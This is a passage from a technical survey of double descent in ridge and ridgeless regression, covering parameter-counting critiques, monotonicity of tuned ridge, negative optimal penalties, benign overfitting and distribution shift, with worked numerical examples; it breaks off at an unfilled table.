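One recent result suggests that the linear explanation carries over in part. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which yields one set of weights, with a method that adds noise to the training steps and averages the predictions of many sets of weights. The averaging approximates a Bayesian prediction under a normal prior on the weights, which in linear regression is exactly the ridge solution. Only ordinary training produced the peak. With completely random labels in ten classes, the averaged prediction's loss stayed near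 log 10, the loss from giving every class equal probability, while the loss of ordinary training at the peak was about four times as high.

### Does the second descent come from miscounting parameters?

The textbook U-curve plots test error against model complexity, while double descent curves plot it against the number of parameters. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examine Belkin's experiments on trees, boosting and linear regression, and argue that these are different quantities and that confusing them produces the second descent.

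Trees are the clearest case. Belkin's group added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more parameters by averaging over more and more trees. Adding leaves gives a U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, adding trees gives a curve that only falls, and joining the two produces the double descent. When Curth and colleagues switched from adding leaves to adding trees earlier, the peak moved or disappeared. The boosting experiment likewise adds boosting rounds first and extra models afterwards.

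In linear regression the switch is less visible, because every parameter is just one more feature. Curth and colleagues show that once d exceeds n, the smallest-norm fit is the same as a two-step procedure:

1. Find the n directions in which the training inputs vary, without looking at the labels.
2. Run ordinary least squares on those n directions.

Features beyond the n-th therefore improve the directions without increasing the number of coefficients fitted to the labels. Curth and colleagues controlled the two kinds of growth separately, which let them place a peak wherever they chose, produce several peaks, and obtain a second descent in models that never fitted their training data exactly.

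They then replaced the parameter count with a measure of how much a prediction depends on individual training labels. A linear method predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, and their measure is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. It differs from the effective number of parameters Σ s/(s + λ), which stays at n for every ridgeless fit past the threshold.

For isotropic data, the measure follows from the variance formulas above. With 500 examples, it is 500 for a model with 250 features, 4,500 for 450 features, 500 for 1,000 features and about 56 for 5,000 features. By this measure, the largest model is the simplest of the four. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the measure, the curves for all three of Belkin's examples became U-shaped.

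This is a convincing account of what extra parameters do, but it is not an alternative to the explanation based on small singular values. For a linear method, the new measure equals n/σ² times the variance of the predictions, so the plot partly shows test error against one of its own components. A change in the kind of parameter also does not explain the error peak in the table above, where the model has the same 500 features in every row. Curth and colleagues call their work complementary to the exact theory and leave the case of deep networks open.

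*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) supports their explanation with a different argument. In its analysis, every interpolating model stores the same amount of information about the training labels, and only the amount that appears in predictions on new inputs changes with model size.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent is of little practical concern because ordinary regularisation and early stopping remove it. They also note that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it. Their argument seems right for large networks trained in the usual way, but not for every field. Klishin and colleagues point out that engineers who reconstruct a physical system from a few sensors commonly use exactly as many sensors as patterns, which is the worst choice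 without regularisation.

### Triple and multiple descent

Nothing in the mechanism limits it to one peak. Any group of directions that reaches its own threshold can cause one.

Suppose that 100 features have variance 1 and another 400 have variance 0.0001. With about 100 examples, the labels are just enough to determine the strong features, and the weak ones are too faint to absorb much of the noise. Hastie and colleagues' formula for features of unequal variance gives these values for the variance of the ridgeless fit:

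| Examples n | Variance |
|---|---|
| 50 | about σ² |
| 100 | about 25σ² |
| 200 | about 1.7σ² |
| 500 | no finite limit |
| 1,000 | σ² |

The peak at n = 100 is finite because the weak features act like a small ridge penalty on the strong ones. The peak at n = 500 is the usual one, where d = n. If the true coefficients of the strong features are large enough for the early examples to help, the test error falls three times, which is why this is called "triple descent".

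*The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists several other ways to get extra peaks, including random-feature models with one peak tied to the number of inputs and another to the number of features, and a construction for linear regression that puts any number of peaks at chosen places. Huang, Ye and colleagues observe that in most of these, the extra peaks are built in on purpose.

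Data augmentation, a routine practice that adds altered copies of each training example, can produce several peaks in test error. Suppose each copy randomly swaps the two features within every pair. A swap leaves the pair's sum unchanged but flips the sign of its difference. The copies therefore add no information about the d/2 sums, but they do add new rows of data for the differences. With m original examples, the sums reach their own threshold at d = 2m, however many copies there are. In simulations that shuffled features within blocks of two or three, the original data gave one peak and the augmented data gave several. Gene-expression measurements mixed with synthetic samples from a generative model gave two peaks, because the synthetic samples varied in fewer directions than the real ones.

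Huang and colleagues prove a rule that locates these peaks from the directions in which each example has zero variance. If no example has such a direction and all the examples share the same principal axes, the variance diverges only at d = n, though finite bumps like the one at n = 100 remain possible. They analyse the limit where the penalty shrinks to zero, and note that a fixed ridge penalty would smooth out these divergences.

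## Whether tuning makes more data and larger models always help

In the example with 500 features, the ridgeless fit gets worse as the training set grows from 250 examples towards 500, while the ridge fit at λ = 125 keeps improving. Statisticians call a learning curve monotone if the expected test error never rises as data are added, and the term also applies to curves over model size. Monotonicity is a weak requirement, since a model that always predicts zero meets it. Least squares without a penalty still does not guarantee it, so paying for more data or a larger model can increase the error.

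Nakkiran and colleagues proved in 2020 that more data or a larger model never increases the test error of tuned ridge regression when the features are isotropic and Gaussian. They also found a case where this fails, and made a conjecture about the cases in between.

### One more example

At the best penalty, λ* = dσ²/‖β‖², the expected test error is

σ² + E Σ σ²/(s + λ*),

where the sum runs over the d directions. The formula for λ* does not contain n, so a new example changes only the values of s.

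A new example x adds the matrix xxᵀ to XᵀX. Along any direction v, the training inputs' total squared length, vᵀXᵀXv, increases by (xᵀv)², which cannot be negative. So if we list the d values of s from largest to smallest before and after, no entry goes down (this is part of Cauchy's interlacing theorem). Each term σ²/(s + λ*) falls as s rises, so the sum cannot go up. This is true for every training set and every added example, so it is true on average.

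The proof compares two training sets without calculating the error of either, and Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that no simple formula for the error exists. It therefore holds for every n, d, σ and β, even when n and d are small. With a Gaussian prior on β, tuned ridge is the posterior mean, so its error averaged over the prior cannot rise with more data. The proof also rules out a rise for each individual β, which the averaging argument does not.

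The same comparison works for other penalties, up to a point. For a general λ, the expected squared error along one direction is

(λ²c² + σ²s)/(s + λ)², with c² = ‖β‖²/d,

and this falls as s rises, for every s, exactly when λ is at least half of λ*. So any penalty from half the best value upwards gives a monotone curve. In the 500-feature example that means λ ≥ 62.5, and the cost of using 62.5 is small: at n = 500 the excess risk is 0.42, against 0.39 at the best penalty.

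When the penalty λ is below half its best value, a direction that the data barely cover can add more to the excess risk than one they miss completely. With λ = 1, a direction with s = 0 contributes 0.002, because the fit along it is zero and the true coefficient is small. A direction with s near 1 contributes 0.063, about thirty times as much, because the fit follows the noise. Near n = d there are many such directions, and the peak in the error returns. Patil and colleagues later proved a partial converse, that in the limit of large n and d the error can rise as data are added if the penalty is badly chosen.

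### One more feature

For model size, Nakkiran and colleagues suppose that the inputs have p isotropic features and that the model sees only d random combinations of them. The part of the signal that the model cannot see again acts as extra label noise, so the effective noise variance is

σ̃² = σ² + (1 − d/p)‖θ‖²,

where θ holds the p true coefficients. The best penalty is pσ̃²/‖θ‖². (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of p/d, which does not affect the theorem.)

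At this penalty the excess risk can be written as one sum over all p directions:

(‖θ‖²/p) · E Σ λ*/(s + λ*),

with s = 0 for the p − d directions outside the model. A direction that the model leaves out costs exactly as much as a direction that it includes but has no data on. Adding a feature adds a column to the data matrix, which raises the values of s or leaves them alone, just as adding a row does. It also lowers σ̃² and so lowers λ*. Both changes make every term smaller, so a larger model is never worse.

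For 500 examples, p = 1,000, ‖θ‖ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the large-size formulas give these excess risks:

| Features d | Best λ | No penalty | λ = 250 at every size | Best λ at each size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,000 | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 750 | no finite limit | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 750 | 500 | 1.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best penalty for the largest model is too weak for the smaller ones. At 250 features, a model with this penalty does slightly worse than always predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 1.

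This result depends on what the added features contain. In the table, each one carries a new share of the signal. Suppose instead that 500 features already carry the whole signal, with ‖β‖ = 1, and we add 500 irrelevant ones. With 500 examples, the excess risk at the best penalty rises from 0.39 to 0.64. The best λ doubles from 125 to 250, which limits the increase, but ridge regression shrinks useful and useless coefficients alike. Tuning the penalty therefore makes a larger model better when the added features are, on average, as informative as the existing ones, but not in every case.

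### Two coordinates that need different penalties

More data can also hurt tuned ridge regression, as Nakkiran and colleagues show with a two-feature example. With probability 0.98 the input is (1, 0) and the label is exactly 1. With probability 0.02 the input is (0, 1) and the label is +20 or −20, each equally likely. The expected label is linear in the input, with coefficients 1 and 0. The ±20 labels add 0.02 × 400 = 8 to the test error of any model.

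With one training example, the best penalty is about 0.167 and the expected test error is just below 8.157. With two examples, the best penalty is about 0.643 and the error is above 8.179. The second example therefore raises the excess risk from 0.157 to 0.179. The same calculation gives 0.180 for three examples and 0.175 for four, so the harm is small and short-lived, but no choice of λ avoids it.

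With a single clean example, the first coefficient is exactly right if λ is zero, and any positive λ shrinks the fitted value, 1/(1 + λ), below the true value of 1. A noisy example sets the second coefficient to ±20/(1 + λ), where the true value is 0, so the best λ for that coefficient is infinite. Adding a second example roughly doubles the chance that the training set contains a noisy input, from 2% to 4%. The penalty has to go up to limit the resulting error in the second coefficient, which makes the first less accurate. Two separate penalties, zero on the first coordinate and infinite on the second, would reduce the excess risk from 0.020 with one example to 0.0004 with two.

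More data can hurt even when λ is chosen after seeing the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues considered a version of their problem where the two kinds of input are equally likely and the noisy labels are ±10. With one training example, the ideal choice is λ = 0 if the example is clean and λ = ∞ if it is noisy. With two, half of all training sets contain one of each, and the same λ must apply to both. Even with the ideal λ for every training set, the excess risk rises from 0.25 with one example to about 0.37 with two.

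The example breaks two assumptions of the theorem, because the noise depends on the input and the features are far from Gaussian, with exactly one of them nonzero in each data point. Unequal noise is common in real data, where some kinds of input have much less reliable labels than others, so the assumption of equal noise limits where the theorem applies.

When the signal is stronger in some directions than in others, more than one penalty may also be needed. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) gives a condition under which, for large n and d, no other way of shrinking the fit direction by direction beats ordinary ridge. Roughly, the signal must be spread evenly over the directions at every level of feature variance, though the variances themselves may be very unequal.

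### The conjecture for correlated features

The ordinary case, between the isotropic theorem and the two-feature counterexample, has Gaussian features with any covariance matrix Σ, equal noise and a fixed β. Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that tuned ridge regression is monotone in n here too. Their evidence included the simulation with 30 features of unequal variance. Without a penalty, the test error peaked near 15 examples and again at 30. With the best λ at each n, the error averaged over 5,000 trials fell throughout.

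The isotropic proof does not carry over because the best λ now changes with n. Adding an example changes both the values of s and the penalty, so the terms in the error no longer all fall. Nakkiran and colleagues reduced the conjecture to a condition on random matrices. In effect, the condition is that adding an example and readjusting λ to keep the variance fixed does not increase the bias for any β. They checked this numerically in many cases but could prove it only for isotropic features.

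If we know Σ, or can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, we can avoid the problem by rescaling the features to be isotropic, so that the theorem applies. This amounts to penalising bᵀΣb, the average squared size of the predictions, instead of ‖b‖². The resulting curve is monotone, but it may lie above the curve for ordinary tuned ridge at every n, because rescaling discards the information that strong directions often carry more of the signal.

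### Averaging over subsets of the data

Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved the conjecture in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. Wu and Xu had already discussed the case of general covariance with the signal spread evenly over directions. Patil and Du allow a fixed β and also labels that are not linear in the features; the nonlinear remainder then acts as noise.

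Their route is indirect. Choose k of the n examples, compute the ridgeless fit to those k, do the same for every other subset of size k, and average all the fits. Patil and Du show that in the limit this average is equivalent to a single ridge fit on all n examples, with a penalty that depends on k. For isotropic features, their equations give

λ = (n − k)(d − k)/k, for k no larger than n or d.

The extreme case k = 1 is easy to check. The smallest-norm fit to one example is xy/‖x‖², and ‖x‖² is close to d, so the average over the n examples is about Xᵀy/(nd). The formula gives a penalty of nearly nd, which makes XᵀX negligible, so the ridge solution is also about Xᵀy/(nd).

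Larger subsets correspond to smaller penalties, and the penalty is zero when the subset size k equals n or d. In the example with 500 features and 1,000 examples, the best penalty of 125 corresponds to subsets of about 412 examples. The ridge fit also has about 412 effective parameters, and Patil and Du's equations imply that the two numbers agree for any covariance.

Averaging many fits that each interpolate a different small subset of the data is a form of ridge regression. Patil and Du checked this equivalence on three datasets of small images, CIFAR-10, MNIST and USPS. They used the data to predict which combinations of subset size k and penalty λ should match, and the resulting fits agreed closely with averages over 100 subsets.

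This equivalence makes monotonicity almost immediate. Write A(n, k) for the limiting error of the averaged fit. If k stays the same and n grows, each separate fit is as good as before, but the subsets overlap less, so their errors cancel better and A falls. Now let k₀ be the best subset size for n examples. With a larger number n′ we can still use subsets of size k₀, so

best error at n′ ≤ A(n′, k₀) ≤ A(n, k₀) = best error at n.

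The best averaged fit and the best ridge fit have the same error, so tuned ridge is monotone as well. This is difficult to prove directly because the error of ridge regression has no convenient shape as a function of λ, whereas the error of the averaged fit has a simple shape as a function of k and n.

The theorem assumes that the features are linear mixtures of many independent variables, which rules out the two-feature counterexample. It also holds the signal-to-noise ratio fixed as d/n changes. Under these assumptions, Patil and Du prove that the tuned error rises with d/n, so more data help when d is fixed, and adding features without increasing the total signal hurts when n is fixed, as in the example with 500 irrelevant features.

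In 2024, Patil and colleagues extended the result to negative penalties and to test data that differ from the training data. They also showed that the tuned error falls as the signal-to-noise ratio rises.

### Is the exact conjecture still open?

A limit theorem does not rule out a small rise in error between, for example, 20 and 21 examples. As of December 2026, there appears to be no known proof or counterexample for the conjecture at finite n and d. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) calls exact analysis of ridge prediction error challenging even in a simplified Gaussian model, and offers an approximation instead.

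The closest recent progress is in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025), which reports that versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved monotonicity for maximum likelihood in several families of probability distributions. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the data most probable. Sellke and Yin posed the questions, asked for extensions and checked the proofs. When maximum likelihood is used to fit a Gaussian distribution with unknown covariance, each added example lowers the expected log loss, but by less than the one before.

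Their result covers unpenalised linear regression with Gaussian features and noise. The expected loss is infinite unless there are at least two more examples than dimensions, so the theorem applies only on the side of the threshold where the error of least squares falls with more data anyway. Ridge regression with more parameters than examples is a harder problem because the best λ changes with n.

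### Random features and infinite width

The effect of model size has to be analysed differently when the features are nonlinear. Random-feature regression uses a network with one hidden layer of width D, where the first layer's weights are random and fixed and only the last layer is trained, by ridge regression. As D grows, the model approaches kernel ridge regression, the infinite-width case.

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, derived a formula for the test error of this model and used it to prove that, with the best ridge penalty at each size, the error always falls as the number of features or examples grows. Infinite width is therefore better than any finite width, whatever the function to be learned.

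The kernel of a random-feature model splits the functions it can represent into independent components, some of which the model learns more readily than others, and a finite model captures a fraction of each. Simon and colleagues show that these fractions sum to at most the smaller of n, the number of training examples, and D, the number of random features, with equality when the penalty is zero. A model with fewer features than training examples therefore cannot use all its data.

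Limited width also acts like a ridge penalty. Simon and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a random-feature model's prediction, averaged over draws of its random weights, resembles an infinite-width prediction with a larger ridge. A narrow model therefore has some unavoidable shrinkage, along with extra variance from its random weights. An infinite-width model has neither, and tuning its ridge can add whatever shrinkage is useful.

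Widening the model avoids the problem of irrelevant features because every new feature comes from the same random distribution as the old ones. The wider model approximates the same kernel more accurately and is still biased towards the same kind of function.

The proof assumes that the kernel's components are independent Gaussian variables, and the error formula becomes exact only when n, D and the number of components grow together. Simon and colleagues found that the formula matched experiments closely even at modest sizes. They describe their theorem as resolving the conjecture of Nakkiran and colleagues, but because of the Gaussian assumption it does not settle the exact version either. They would like to prove that the best test error of real networks, over all training settings, is also always lower at a larger width, but they have shown this only for networks whose first layer is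 not trained.

### Image classifiers in 2020

Nakkiran and colleagues had already looked for the pattern in experiments. They multiplied each 28 × 28 pixel image in Fashion-MNIST by a random matrix, set the negative results to zero (the ReLU function) and fitted the ten classes by ridge regression. With 500 training images and a weak penalty, the test error rose to a peak and then fell as the number of random features grew. With the best penalty there was no peak, as Simon and colleagues' theorem later predicted.

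Nakkiran and colleagues then trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths, in which every layer learns. The networks classified small pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each trained for a million steps of stochastic gradient descent on randomly flipped and cropped pictures. The researchers chose this setting because test error there peaks at a certain width even without added label noise. Weight decay took the place of the ridge penalty.

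With too little or no weight decay, the peak appeared. At the best weight decay for each width, the test error was "largely monotonic". The best weight decay changed with width, and no single value suited every network. This agrees loosely with the random-projection model, where the best λ falls from 1,000 to 250 between the smallest and largest sizes in the table. The linear theory doesn't predict how the best weight decay should change in a network whose features change during training, and the evidence here comes from one family of networks on one dataset.

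*The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) supports the same conclusion for multilayer networks with a different penalty, one on the products of weights along each path from input to output. It proves that no single penalty strength meets the requirements of all widths. The error guarantee for networks below the interpolation threshold needs a penalty that grows with the noise and the size of the network, and that penalty is too strong for the widest networks to reach their lowest error. Comparing widths at one shared penalty strength can therefore show a rise in test error that tuning each width separately would have removed.

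## When the best penalty is zero or negative

With noisy labels, the best λ has been positive in almost every example so far. In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) studied data where the best λ is zero or negative. They attribute this to the presence of many weak features, which shrink the fit just as a ridge penalty does, sometimes by more than is useful.

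### Weak features add up to a ridge

The ridge solution has a second form, which gives the same b:

b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

XXᵀ is the n × n matrix of inner products between training examples. The penalty only adds a multiple of the identity to this matrix, so anything else that adds such a multiple has the same effect.

Suppose there are 100 examples, 10 strong features of variance 1 and 100,000 weak features of variance 0.001, all independent and normal. XXᵀ is the sum of a strong part and a weak part. Each diagonal entry of the weak part is a sum of 100,000 squares that average 0.001, so it is 100, plus or minus about 0.4. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of 100,000 products of random sign, so it is 0, plus or minus about 0.3. The weak part is therefore close to 100 times the identity, and the ridgeless fit to all 100,010 features gives the strong ones nearly the same coefficients as ridge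 regression on those ten alone with λ = 100. This built-in shrinkage is called the implicit ridge.

Kobak and colleagues prove that adding random features to any linear model can act as a ridge penalty. Suppose we add q independent random features, each with variance λ/q, and compute the smallest-norm exact fit. As q grows, the coefficients of the original features converge to the ridge solution with penalty λ, and the predictions converge to the ridge predictions. In a simulation with 64 examples and 50 real features, where the best penalty was 31, about 200 random features came very close to this limit.

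Random noise in the inputs acts as an extra ridge term. Hastie and colleagues trace this result to Webb in 1994 and Bishop in 1995, before the interest in overparameterised models.

### Subtracting some of the ridge

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the whole signal is split equally among the ten strong features, with ‖β‖² = 0.25. The best penalty for these features alone is 10 × 1/0.25 = 40. The weak features already act as a penalty of 100, so bringing the total down to 40 requires an explicit λ of −60. The fit then keeps about 71% of each strong feature's least-squares coefficient, compared with about half at λ = 0.

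The weak features complicate this slightly. The fit gives them small weights, which carry some label noise into new predictions, and these weights grow as λ falls. When we count that noise, the best λ is closer to −50. The large-size formulas give these excess risks:

| Fit | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0.250 |
| Ten strong features, no penalty | 0.111 |
| All features, λ = 0 | 0.093 |
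| All features, λ = −50 | 0.080 |
| Ten strong features, λ = 40 | 0.075 |

A negative λ removes most of the error added by the excess shrinkage, but the improvement is only about 1% of the total test error, which includes a noise variance of 1.

A negative λ rewards large weights, so when d exceeds n the ridge objective has no minimum. Along a direction with s = 0, b can grow without changing the fit, and the objective falls without bound. The formula above still gives a single answer if λ is greater than minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which keeps every eigenvalue of XXᵀ + λI positive. That answer minimises the objective among weighted sums of the training examples. In the example, the weak features alone keep every eigenvalue of XXᵀ above roughly 94, so λ = −60 is safe. Isotropic data leave much less room for a negative λ. With 500 features and 450 examples, the smallest eigenvalue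 is typically about 1.3.

A negative penalty overshoots the training labels, which the ridgeless solution fits exactly. It makes the filter s/(s + λ) larger than one. When λ is −60, the filter is about 2.5 in the directions where s is about 100, so the fitted values there are about 2.5 times the labels and the training error is no longer zero.

### Rats, digits and a simpler correction

Kobak and colleagues started from a genomics dataset that recorded the activity of 3,116 genes in the livers of 64 rats, along with ten clinical measurements to predict. When they used 50 randomly chosen genes, the ten-fold cross-validation error had a clear minimum at a positive λ, and smaller values overfitted badly. With all the genes, the smallest λ they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements. For four others the minimum was at an intermediate λ, but the error near λ = 0 was almost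 as low. They didn't try negative values on these data.

In a simulation with 64 examples, all features had the same coefficient and a slight positive correlation with one another, which created one strong direction that carried the whole signal. The signal was ten times as strong as the noise. The best λ turned negative at about 600 features and reached −150 at 1,000. Without the correlation, the best λ was positive and grew in proportion to d, in line with the formula dσ²/‖β‖².

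They also fitted 64 MNIST images with 2,000 random features, using the digit itself, 0 to 9, as the label. The best λ was about −80, averaged over the 80 of 100 training sets in which the smallest eigenvalue was above 100. In the other 20 sets, the test error rose sharply as λ approached minus the smallest eigenvalue, which was as low as 40 in one of them. Averaged over all 100 sets, the error fell only until λ reached about −35. A negative penalty that lowers the error on one training set can therefore greatly increase it on another.

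Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, proposes a safer correction, which is to compute the smallest-norm exact fit and multiply it by a constant larger than one. This enlarges the fit equally in every direction, whereas a negative λ enlarges it most in the weak directions, which are mostly noise. In the example above, multiplying by 1.41 lowers the excess risk from 0.093 to 0.078, slightly better than the best negative λ. On MNIST features like Kobak's, Freeman also found a slightly lower test error with the best multiplier than with the best negative penalty. Multiplying did not help on the rat data, so the low errors near λ = 0 in that data are not evidence that a negative penalty would have done better. Freeman's theorems cover normally distributed inputs with far more features than examples and very unequal variances.

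### Which signals call for a negative penalty

If a random signal favours no direction, the best penalty is dσ²/‖β‖², which is positive whenever there is noise. Hastie and colleagues prove that, in this case, tuned ridge always beats the ridgeless solution for large n and d. Kobak's simulation doesn't satisfy this assumption, because its signal points along the direction in which the inputs vary most.

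Wu and Xu work out which signals give which sign. They let n and d grow in proportion and split the derivative of the test error with respect to λ into a variance part and a bias part. Raising λ always lowers the variance. Its effect on the bias depends on how the squared coefficients vary with the variance of the features:

- If strong directions have larger coefficients and d exceeds n, any positive λ adds bias. When the noise is low enough, the best λ is negative.
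- If weak directions have larger coefficients and d exceeds n, raising λ from zero reduces the bias. The best λ is positive even when the labels contain no noise.
- If d is below n, the best λ is never negative.

In the second case, a penalty helps because the fit misses part of the signal when there are more features than examples. The missed part acts like label noise, and the fit wrongly attributes some of it to the strong features. A penalty limits this error, whereas ridge regression usually helps by adding bias to reduce variance. In the first case, the fit gets most of the signal right, but the weak features act as an implicit ridge that shrinks it too much. When d is below n, least squares is unbiased, so there is no implicit ridge to cancel.

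Enough noise makes the best λ positive again. The amount needed depends on d/n, and in Wu and Xu's examples it increases as the model grows, because more weak features add more implicit ridge regularisation.

Patil and colleagues relax the alignment condition. In one of their examples, the signal is an equal mix of the strongest and weakest directions, so the coefficients do not rise steadily with feature variance. The best λ is still negative when the noise variance is 0.01 and d is well above n.

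The first case may be common in practice. Kobak and colleagues point to principal component regression, which keeps only the directions of highest variance and works well on many datasets with far more features than examples. Hastie and colleagues give a natural reason. If every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, and the labels depend on those variables, then the signal lies in the high-variance directions. In their calculations, the best λ goes to zero when d is much larger than n, even though the labels are noisy. They considered only λ ≥ 0, so the true optimum may be negative.

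### The total ridge

Patil and colleagues' formulas combine the explicit and the implicit penalty in a single number. Let v be the variance of the inputs along each principal direction of the features, and c the true coefficient there. For large n and d, the total ridge K solves

K = λ + Σ vK/(nv + K),

where the sum runs over all d directions. A direction so weak that nv is far below K adds its variance v to the total. A direction so strong that nv is far above K adds only about K/n. In the example at λ = 0, the weak features contribute 100 and the ten strong ones about 5, so K is 105. On isotropic data with d above n and λ = 0, the solution is K = d − n.

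The test error, including the noise, is then

[σ² + Σ vc²K²/(nv + K)²] / [1 − (1/n) Σ (nv/(nv + K))²].

The sum in the numerator is the part of the signal that the total ridge shrinks away. The denominator is below one and gets smaller as the fit follows the labels more freely. Raising λ increases K, which increases both the numerator and the denominator, and the best λ balances these two effects.

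### Benign overfitting

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when the smallest-norm exact fit to noisy labels can approach the lowest possible test error as n grows. They called this benign overfitting. Their answer separates k strong directions from the rest, the tail. Up to constant factors, label noise adds

σ² (k/n + n/R), with R = (Σ v)²/Σ v²,

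to the excess risk, where both sums run over the tail. The first term is the usual price of estimating k coefficients from n examples. The second is the price of storing the remaining noise in the tail, and it is small when the tail contains many more than n directions of similar variance. In the running example, k/n is 0.1 and R is 100,000, so n/R is 0.001. The fit reproduces 100 noisy labels exactly, and almost the whole bound comes from the ten strong coefficients that any regression would have to estimate.

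The signal also has to survive. Tsigler and Bartlett (2023), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, extended the analysis to explicit penalties. The effective penalty is

(λ + Σ v)/n,

again summing over the tail, and the fit keeps a strong direction only if its variance is well above this number. In the example the effective penalty is 100/100 = 1, equal to the variance of the strong features, which is why the ridgeless fit loses half of each strong coefficient. The noise does little harm there, but the shrinkage does. For overfitting to be benign, the tail needs enough directions to spread the noise thinly, and its total variance must still be small compared with n times the variance of the strong directions. A negative λ lowers the effective penalty when the tail is too heavy.

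### Tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Few sets of features meet these conditions exactly. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify overfitting by what happens to the ridgeless fit as n goes to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the test error tends to σ², tempered if it tends to a finite value above σ², and catastrophic if it grows without limit. With infinitely many features, the outcome depends on how quickly their variances fall:

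| Variance of the i-th feature | Ridgeless test error for large n | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i log²(i + 1)) | σ² | benign |
| i⁻ᵃ, with a above 1 | aσ² | tempered |
| e⁻ⁱ | about nσ² | catastrophic |

The denominator of the test-error formula explains the table. At λ = 0, the equation for K makes the fractions nv/(nv + K) add up to exactly n. If the variances fall exponentially, nearly all the fractions are close to 1 or 0, so their squares add up to almost n and the denominator is close to zero. The same happens at the interpolation threshold, where n directions have to fit n labels. For variances i⁻ᵃ, the squares add up to (1 − 1/a)n, so the denominator is 1/a. If the variances fall barely fast enough for their sum to be finite, most of the total comes from very many tiny fractions, whose squares are negligible, so the denominator is close to 1.

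These classes describe a limit, so they don't measure the harm from overfitting at a particular sample size n. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting* (Zhou, Simon and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the cost of overfitting as the test error of the ridgeless fit divided by that of the tuned fit. A cost of 1 means that tuning doesn't reduce test error.

The ratio of the ridgeless test error to the best test error over λ ≥ 0 is bounded. The numerator of the test-error formula is smallest at λ = 0, because K is smallest there, and the denominator at the best λ is at most one. The ratio is therefore at most one divided by the ridgeless denominator. This bound depends on n and the feature variances but not on the signal or the noise. With 500 isotropic features and 250 examples, the bound is 2. For ‖β‖ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the actual ratio is (0.25 + 0.75)/(0.25 + 0.64), or about 1.12. For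 variances that fall as i⁻ᵃ, the ratio is at most a in the limit, for any signal and noise level.

### Tasks that require a near-perfect fit

In a 2023 paper, Simon and colleagues proved that infinite width is best for random-feature models. They also showed that, for a large class of tasks with little noise, a model gets close to the lowest test error only if its training error is much smaller than its test error.

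Power laws show where this comes from. Let the i-th feature have variance i⁻ᵃ, let it contribute i⁻ᵇ to the variance of the labels, and suppose for now that there is no noise. Write t = 1 − λ/K, so that t = 1 is the ridgeless fit, a smaller t means a positive penalty, and a larger t a negative one. For large n, the test error is proportional to

t¹⁻ᵇ / (1 − (1 − 1/a)t),

and it is lowest at t = (1 − 1/b)/(1 − 1/a). The training error is (1 − t)² times the test error.

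With a = 1.5 and b = 1.2, the best t is 0.5, and the training error of the tuned fit is a quarter of its test error. With b = 1.5, the best t is 1, so the tuned fit interpolates. With b = 1.8, the best t is 1.33 and the best λ is negative. The best λ changes sign at b = a, which agrees with Wu and Xu's condition, since b above a means the strong features have the larger coefficients.

Noise narrows the range of such tasks. When the calculation includes noise, the best λ is zero or negative only if σ² is at most (b − a)/(a − 1) times the signal that the ridgeless fit misses. For a = 1.5 and b = 1.8, this factor is 0.6. The missed signal shrinks as n grows, but σ² does not, so if the labels contain any noise, a positive penalty eventually becomes best. Simon and colleagues found that standard image-recognition tasks belong to their class when the model is a kernel derived from a wide convolutional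 network. These image datasets have very few wrong labels, which may be why Zhang and colleagues gained nothing from a ridge penalty on MNIST.

### When the test data differ from the training data

So far we have assumed that the test and training examples come from the same source. Patil and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a negative penalty can then be best even when d is below n.

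The case of one feature shows how. Suppose that the slope is c in the training data but c₀ in the test data. The least-squares slope has mean c and variance σ²/s. Minimising the expected squared distance between the ridge slope and c₀ gives

λ = (σ² − s·c(c₀ − c)) / (c·c₀),

if c and c₀ have the same sign. When the two slopes are equal, this is σ²/c² again. In the example with five points, s is 10, σ² is 0.25 and the training slope is 1. If the test slope is 2, the best λ is −4.875, which nearly doubles the fitted slope. If the test slope is 0.5, the best λ is 10.5. The penalty here corrects for the change in the slope much more than for noise.

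Patil and colleagues prove a general version for large n and d. They show that when d is below n and there is little noise, the best λ is negative if, roughly, the test coefficients are larger than the training coefficients in the same directions. Their illustration has half as many features as examples, and test coefficients twice as large as the training ones.

A change in the inputs alone has a weaker effect. If d is below n, the best λ is never negative. If the signal is random and favours no direction, the best λ is still dσ²/‖β‖² for any test inputs, so a penalty tuned on the original data remains correct. With d above n and a fixed signal, a shift in the inputs can make the best λ negative, even if the training features are isotropic, when the test inputs vary most along the signal and the noise is low. The fit shrinks the signal in every direction, and the test inputs vary most in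 the directions where this shrinkage adds the most error.

Patil and colleagues tried this on MNIST, with 64 training images and 1,000 random features, and changed the test set by leaving out some of the digits. Converted to the convention used here, the best penalties were:

| Digits missing from the test set | Best λ |
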